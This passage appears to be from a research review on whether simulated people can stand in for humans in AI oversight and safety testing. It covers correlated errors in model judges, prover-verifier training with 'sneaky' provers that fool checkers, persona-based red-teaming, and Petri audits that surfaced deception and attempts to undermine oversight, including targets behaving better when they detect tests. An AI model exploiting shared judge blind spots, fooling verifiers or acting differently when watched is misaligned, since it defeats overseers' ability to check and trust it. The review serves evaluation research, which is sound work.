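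It also did badly at predicting how reliance differs between subjects, with an average error of 8.3 points. Assuming no differences gives an error of 4.6 points, and Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the study with people would give 3.5. A tiny model that always chose to look the answer up also had an error of 4.6 points, lower than any of the models that sometimes relied on the AI.

Adding personas improved one kind of accuracy but reduced the other. For Phi-3.5-mini, they lowered the average error in reliance rates from 37.8 to 20.0 points but raised the error in differences between subjects from 10.3 to 17.2.

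These results provide little evidence about the best current models, since the largest one tested had 72 billion parameters and none was a frontier model. The original study's published data also leave out participants' individual choices and which wording went with which question, so Wang and Hu had to reconstruct the pairings. Their 3.5-point estimate assumes that each person's choices were independent of one another.

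### Shared blind spots

Even a very accurate model may be a bad substitute for a human judge if it makes the same mistakes as the AI system it judges. Developers train most language models on similar text with similar methods, so the judge can learn the same misconception as the system. It will then approve the error, and the agreement will look like evidence that the answer is correct.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this happens. If two judges accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

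p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two judges each accept 10% of false claims. Both will accept 1% of false claims if their errors are unrelated, and 5.5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on fixed sets of claims. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Choosing models from different families helped very little. When the researchers read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, using different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading them, the share rose slightly.

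Better models may share more of their errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as their abilities improved. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more similar errors among accurate models, and among models from the same developer.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured how much recent models' errors overlap when the models pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance, though they come from three different companies. The correlation between frontier models and much weaker open models was only 0.07.

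The low correlation supports using a weak judge, but weak judges make many more errors of their own. The formula shows the trade-off. Suppose a frontier model is right 92% of the time, and a second model judges the same pairs of responses:

| Second judge | Its accuracy | Error correlation | Repeats the first model's errors | Contradicts its right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another frontier model | 92% | 0.56 | 60% | 4% |
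| A weaker open model | 66% | 0.07 | 45% | 33% |

The weaker judge would expose more of the first model's errors, but it would also dispute a third of that model's right answers. Someone would have to sort the real errors from the false alarms.

These correlations are between models, so they don't show whether a person would have caught the errors that models share. Comparisons with human raters are better evidence. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of model judge, scoring work against written criteria, agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The cause could be shared training, unclear criteria or disagreement among the raters, and the data don't show which.

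In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked literature reviews written by people above those written by AI systems, but a model judge gave the human reviews an Elo rating of 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490, a gap that implies a human review would almost never win. The judge agreed moderately with experts (a correlation of 0.55) on whether a review covered the expected papers. A company could perhaps use it to check coverage, but not to decide whether AI-written reviews are as good as human ones.

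### Training answers that people can check

The best evidence in favour of simulated overseers comes from Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI, who used small models in place of people while training a larger model to write solutions to school mathematics problems. Their method, prover-verifier training, alternates between two models:

1. Train a small model, the verifier, to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
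2. Train a larger model, the prover, in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
3. Train the verifier again on solutions from all the rounds so far, and repeat.

The researchers then asked people to check solutions under time pressure. As training went on, people became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky ones. The small verifier was therefore a useful guide to what people would find easy or hard to check. Sneaky solutions that were better at fooling the verifier were also better at fooling people, which is bad for safety but supports using the verifier as a stand-in.

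Retraining the verifier on solutions designed to fool it may have limited how far the prover could exploit the verifier's flaws. The method also had the advantage of using problems with known answers, so the prover in its helpful role earned a reward only for correct solutions. That check is unavailable for most spreadsheet requests and policy questions, which don't have known answers.

Training the model to produce solutions that were easier to check made it less accurate. Kim and Lee (2026) point out in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that it solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. They avoid most of this loss by dividing the work between two models. One learns to solve the problem, and the other rewrites the solution to make it easier to check while keeping the same answer. In their experiment, the rewritten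 solutions were correct 56.9% of the time and the originals 57.0%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the older method.

The rewritten solutions were generally shorter and better organised, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found them easier to check. They could test this by giving people limited time to judge right and wrong solutions, both original and rewritten, and comparing how often people accept each kind.

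## Can simulated people do the work of red-teamers and their targets?

Safety tests of AI systems involve people in three roles: the red-teamer who tries to make the system misbehave, the ordinary or vulnerable user it might harm, and the novice who might become dangerous with its help.

### Finding failures and estimating how often they happen

Suppose a simulated red-teamer gets the spreadsheet company's assistant to help disguise a fraudulent expense claim. The company can resend the messages and read the reply. If the reply is harmful, the failure is real, even if no person would ever write those messages.

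The simulated tester's realism matters when the company wants to estimate how often customers will encounter the failure, or to claim that no failures exist. If 1,000 simulated conversations produce no failures, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of such conversations would produce one. That figure applies to customers only if they ask for the same kinds of things, in the same ways, as the simulated tester.

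Now suppose simulated testers find 30 failures and human testers find 20, with 8 in common.

| Failures | Number | What the number supports |
|---|---|---|
| Found by either group | 42 | The company has 42 failures to confirm and fix |
| Found only by simulated testers | 22 | Adding simulated testers was worthwhile |
| Found only by people | 12 | Using only simulated testers would have missed these |

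The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many failures exist. Simulated testers found 8 of the 20 failures that people found, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all failures, the 30 they found imply a total of 75, including 33 that neither group found. But if both groups mostly find the obvious failures, 40% is too high and the total is above 75. If the two groups look in different places, the total may be lower.

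None of these numbers measures how often customers will encounter a failure. One of the 12 failures that only people found might affect one customer in 50, while some of the other 22 might need wording that no customer would use. Human red-teamers can't measure this either, because they are trying to cause failures and most customers aren't.

### Testers with personas

Automated red-teaming often starts with a set of test requests, which a language model rewrites to try to get a harmful answer. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) had the model rewrite them from the viewpoint of a particular person. The personas included experts, such as a political strategist, and ordinary users, such as a yoga instructor. The table shows averages over six target models.

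| Persona | Attempts that got an unsafe answer | Variety of wording (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| One expert, a historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| One ordinary user, a yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Experts generated to suit each request | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Ordinary users generated to suit each request | 16.0% | 0.670 |

The best expert persona raised the success rate by 68%. An earlier paper, also called *PersonaTeaming* (2025), reported gains of up to 144.1% over the same automated method.

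The 13.3% doesn't estimate how often real yoga instructors get unsafe answers, because the simulated yoga instructor was also trying to cause a failure. The model received the same rewriting instructions for both kinds of persona. The measure of variety counts repeated words, so two requests worded differently can score as varied even if they expose the same fault. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that personas cover far less than the full range of human expertise and experience, and are sometimes stereotyped.

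Their main evaluation compares personas with another automated method, not with human testers. They also had 11 professionals write their own personas and edit the requests the system produced from them. All 11 were surprised by some results and said they wouldn't have thought of those directions themselves. This supports using personas to give human testers ideas.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares automated and manual attempts at the same challenges. Automation succeeded more often on most of them, especially those that required systematic search, while people sometimes did better where creativity mattered. But the automated attempts didn't imitate people, and each challenge came with a set goal, so the comparison can't show which failures each side would have looked for on its own. Unlike the company in the example, none of these studies separately counts the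 failures found only by simulated testers, only by human testers, and by both.

### Auditors that play the user

In Anthropic's open-source tool Petri, an "auditor" model plays the user, simulates the software tools that the target tries to use, and chooses what to do next. Another model then scores the conversation. Anthropic reported that an early run on 14 leading models, using 111 starting instructions, brought out deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and cooperation with misuse. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has relied on it heavily to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

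An unrealistic auditor can make a system look safer than it is, because a target that detects that it is being tested may behave better than it would with a real user. If such an auditor finds no problems, that is only weak evidence that the system is safe. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures against this problem.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, tested whether more realistic audits give different results. They gave the auditor instructions, tools and code from real deployments. Its "realism win rate", a measure of how hard it is to tell audits from real use, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which the targets cheated on programming tasks didn't change significantly. The less realistic audits therefore seem to have been about as informative for this one kind of failure, although even the improved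 ones could usually be told apart from real use.

Improving only the simulated person may not help much. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes a tool that made individual user messages harder to tell from real ones but didn't make whole audits more realistic. The audits were still recognizable as artificial from the way the story unfolded and from the harmful scenario.

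### Simulated vulnerable users

Researchers can't ethically send people with psychosis to a chatbot to find out whether it makes them worse. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) used Petri to simulate vulnerable users instead. They combined five vulnerabilities, such as depression and mania, with six things a user might want, such as agreement with a distorted belief or a close emotional bond with the chatbot. Each of the 30 simulated users talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations.

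Chatbots behaved worst with users who had psychosis or mania, and tended to get worse as a conversation went on. Replacing the first seriously worrying reply with a safer one also made later replies safer. Tests that check only one reply would miss both the worsening and the effect on later replies.

The scores depend on which models play the user and the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users, and it also got the best average score as a chatbot, 1.02 on a scale where 10 means clearly harmful. With GPT-5 as both user and judge, Claude's score rose to 1.90. The next best chatbot scored 3.02 in the original test, but Weilnhammer and colleagues didn't retest it with GPT-5, so it's unclear whether its score would have changed too.

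Twenty-seven clinicians rated the realism of 488 simulated exchanges at 4.15 out of 5 on average and called only 1% clearly artificial. They also rated how concerning the chatbots' replies were. These ratings correlated at 0.49 with the automated judge's, compared with 0.41 between two clinicians. This is good evidence for the judge, but the realism ratings show only that the simulated patients seemed plausible to clinicians. Weilnhammer and colleagues note that they did not calibrate the simulated users to real patients.

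They call their results a "risk floor" because real patients are more varied and may meet problems that the simulation missed. That is reasonable for the kinds of failure, but not for how often they happen. The simulated users had instructions to provoke failures as well as to stay in character, so real patients could meet these failures less often.

Other projects have relied on similar checks:

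- Mental-health professionals and trainees rated the simulated patients in *SimAI* (2026) as realistic, but the paper points out that this doesn't show that the same psychological processes drive real patients.
- For *SAFE-Teen* (2026), four clinicians compared candidate simulators of teenagers, using 10 conversations.
- Clinicians found the simulated users in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) highly realistic, but an early version of its automated judge was more lenient about chatbot safety than they were.

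None of these four projects reports comparing its simulated users' behaviour with that of real vulnerable people. Developers could make this comparison using past conversations that patients agree to share, without exposing anyone to new risk.

### Simulated targets of persuasion

Tests of persuasion often use a simulated person as the target that an AI system tries to convince or deceive. If the simulated target hands over money to a system that is trying to defraud it, the test shows that the system would attempt the fraud. It doesn't show whether the attempt would have worked on a real person.

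*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated targets with people. GPT-5 argued with human participants, who reported how strongly they held a belief before the conversation, after each message and at the end. About half barely changed how strongly they held the belief. The others changed a lot early in the conversation, then gradually went part of the way back.

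An ordinary prompted model didn't reproduce these patterns. Moore and colleagues built another target that stores its beliefs as a network of linked probabilities. Each argument raises or lowers some of these probabilities, and a language model then writes a reply that fits the new beliefs. A separate language model scored the conversations for human-likeness, giving real people 80.0 out of 100, the network-based target 81.3 and the ordinary prompted model 64.7. Because a model gave these scores, they mainly show that the new target looks plausible. The choice of target also changed how AI persuaders ranked, so a company could identify a different system as the most dangerous if it changed the simulated target.

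Models also respond to different arguments than people do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) used online discussions in which people had confirmed whether a reply changed their view. Models gave less weight than people did to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility. In Moore and colleagues' data, appeals to authority were associated with smaller changes in people's beliefs. A test with a simulated target might therefore underestimate how well a system persuades people through emotion and overestimate how well it persuades them by citing experts.

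Automated persuasion tests rank the same models very differently. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compares nine tests, many of which use a simulated target, on the same 15 models. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. The average rank correlation between the eight reliable tests was only 0.25.

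Refusals explain part of this disagreement, because Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refusal as zero, so a very persuasive model that declined to manipulate anyone could rank last. Refusals lowered the agreement by about a quarter. Most of the disagreement remained without them, so at least some of these tests must be poor measures of how persuasive a model is in general. Earlier checks against people were encouraging for tests that score written arguments, but mixed for tests that measure changes in belief or behaviour.

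### What real novices gain from AI

"Uplift" is the increase in what people can do when they have access to AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always show.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial with hands-on biology. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models during eight weeks of laboratory tasks that model part of the work of producing a virus. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict how many novices would complete the three core tasks.

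| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Real novices | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |

The forecasts are medians. Only nine novices completed all three tasks, four with AI and five without, so the trial couldn't rule out a moderate benefit from AI. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

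AI helped much more in a study of computer-based biology problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that it raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. They describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose about three and a half times. The human studies listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) also range from no significant uplift to large gains. Because results vary this much, an evaluator can't assume that a stand-in that matches one trial will match another.

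### Could simulated novices have predicted these results?

None of these studies ran simulated novices through the same trial. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also doesn't include simulated novices in its list of the three main methods of misuse testing: automated tests, expert red-teaming and trials with people.

A simulated novice would have to be realistic both with and without AI help. Competence leakage makes realism without help especially hard, because the model playing the novice may already know what the AI system would tell it. Suppose help raises real novices' success rate from 5% to 17%, but raises simulated novices' from only 40% to 45%. The simulation would show an uplift of 5 percentage points instead of 12.

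Simulated novices could also make better use of a model's help than real novices do. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often did better than novices who used them. On one test, the models scored 0.49 and the novices scored 0.25, so a simulated novice that copied a model's answer would have scored about twice as high as people did. On another test, the novices beat the best model by 0.28 to 0.21, so a simulated novice that copied its answers would have scored too low.

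Hands-on work requires skills that a conversation can't reproduce, but a lack of these skills was only part of the problem in the laboratory trial. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues) reanalysed the participants' conversations and notebooks. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing suitable materials at one planning step, but only 29 had used a combination and method that could work, partly because the models often gave wrong advice. The models also performed poorly on badly written requests. Newer models no longer make several of these mistakes, so the trial probably understates what novices could do with AI today.

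The novices' recorded requests may be more useful than simulated ones for testing new models, at least for the first message. After that, a new model's replies would differ from the ones the novices were responding to.

The closest test of whether a simulation can predict a trial's results comes from public health. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) simulated the participants in two field trials that encouraged people in Sweden and Ghana to get vaccinated against COVID-19. In the part of the Swedish trial kept for testing, a cash payment raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. Four models trained on related studies predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

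Models trained on a fifth of the trial's own participants seemed to predict much better, but they mostly copied that pilot group's results, including its chance errors. Over the five Swedish treatments, their typical error was 2.3 to 3.0 points, while predicting no effect gave an error of 2.3. GPT-4o's estimate for the payment was close, at 4.2 points, but the trial's results were public before it was trained. The other models were fairly small, so current ones might do better.

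Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*. Their simulated participants reproduced the direction of the effects in three foreign-policy experiments, though not always the size. Zhu and colleagues recommend using such simulations to choose what to test on people. Simulated novices might similarly help researchers choose tasks for an uplift trial.

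Using simulated novices is most tempting when human trials are small. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that found no statistically significant difference in how much two AI models helped novices plan a dangerous biology project, and concludes that neither model offers material uplift. A small trial can't support such a firm conclusion. If none of ten novices succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%. Adding a thousand simulated novices would make the estimate look far more precise, but the company would learn little more unless their results closely matched those of real novices.
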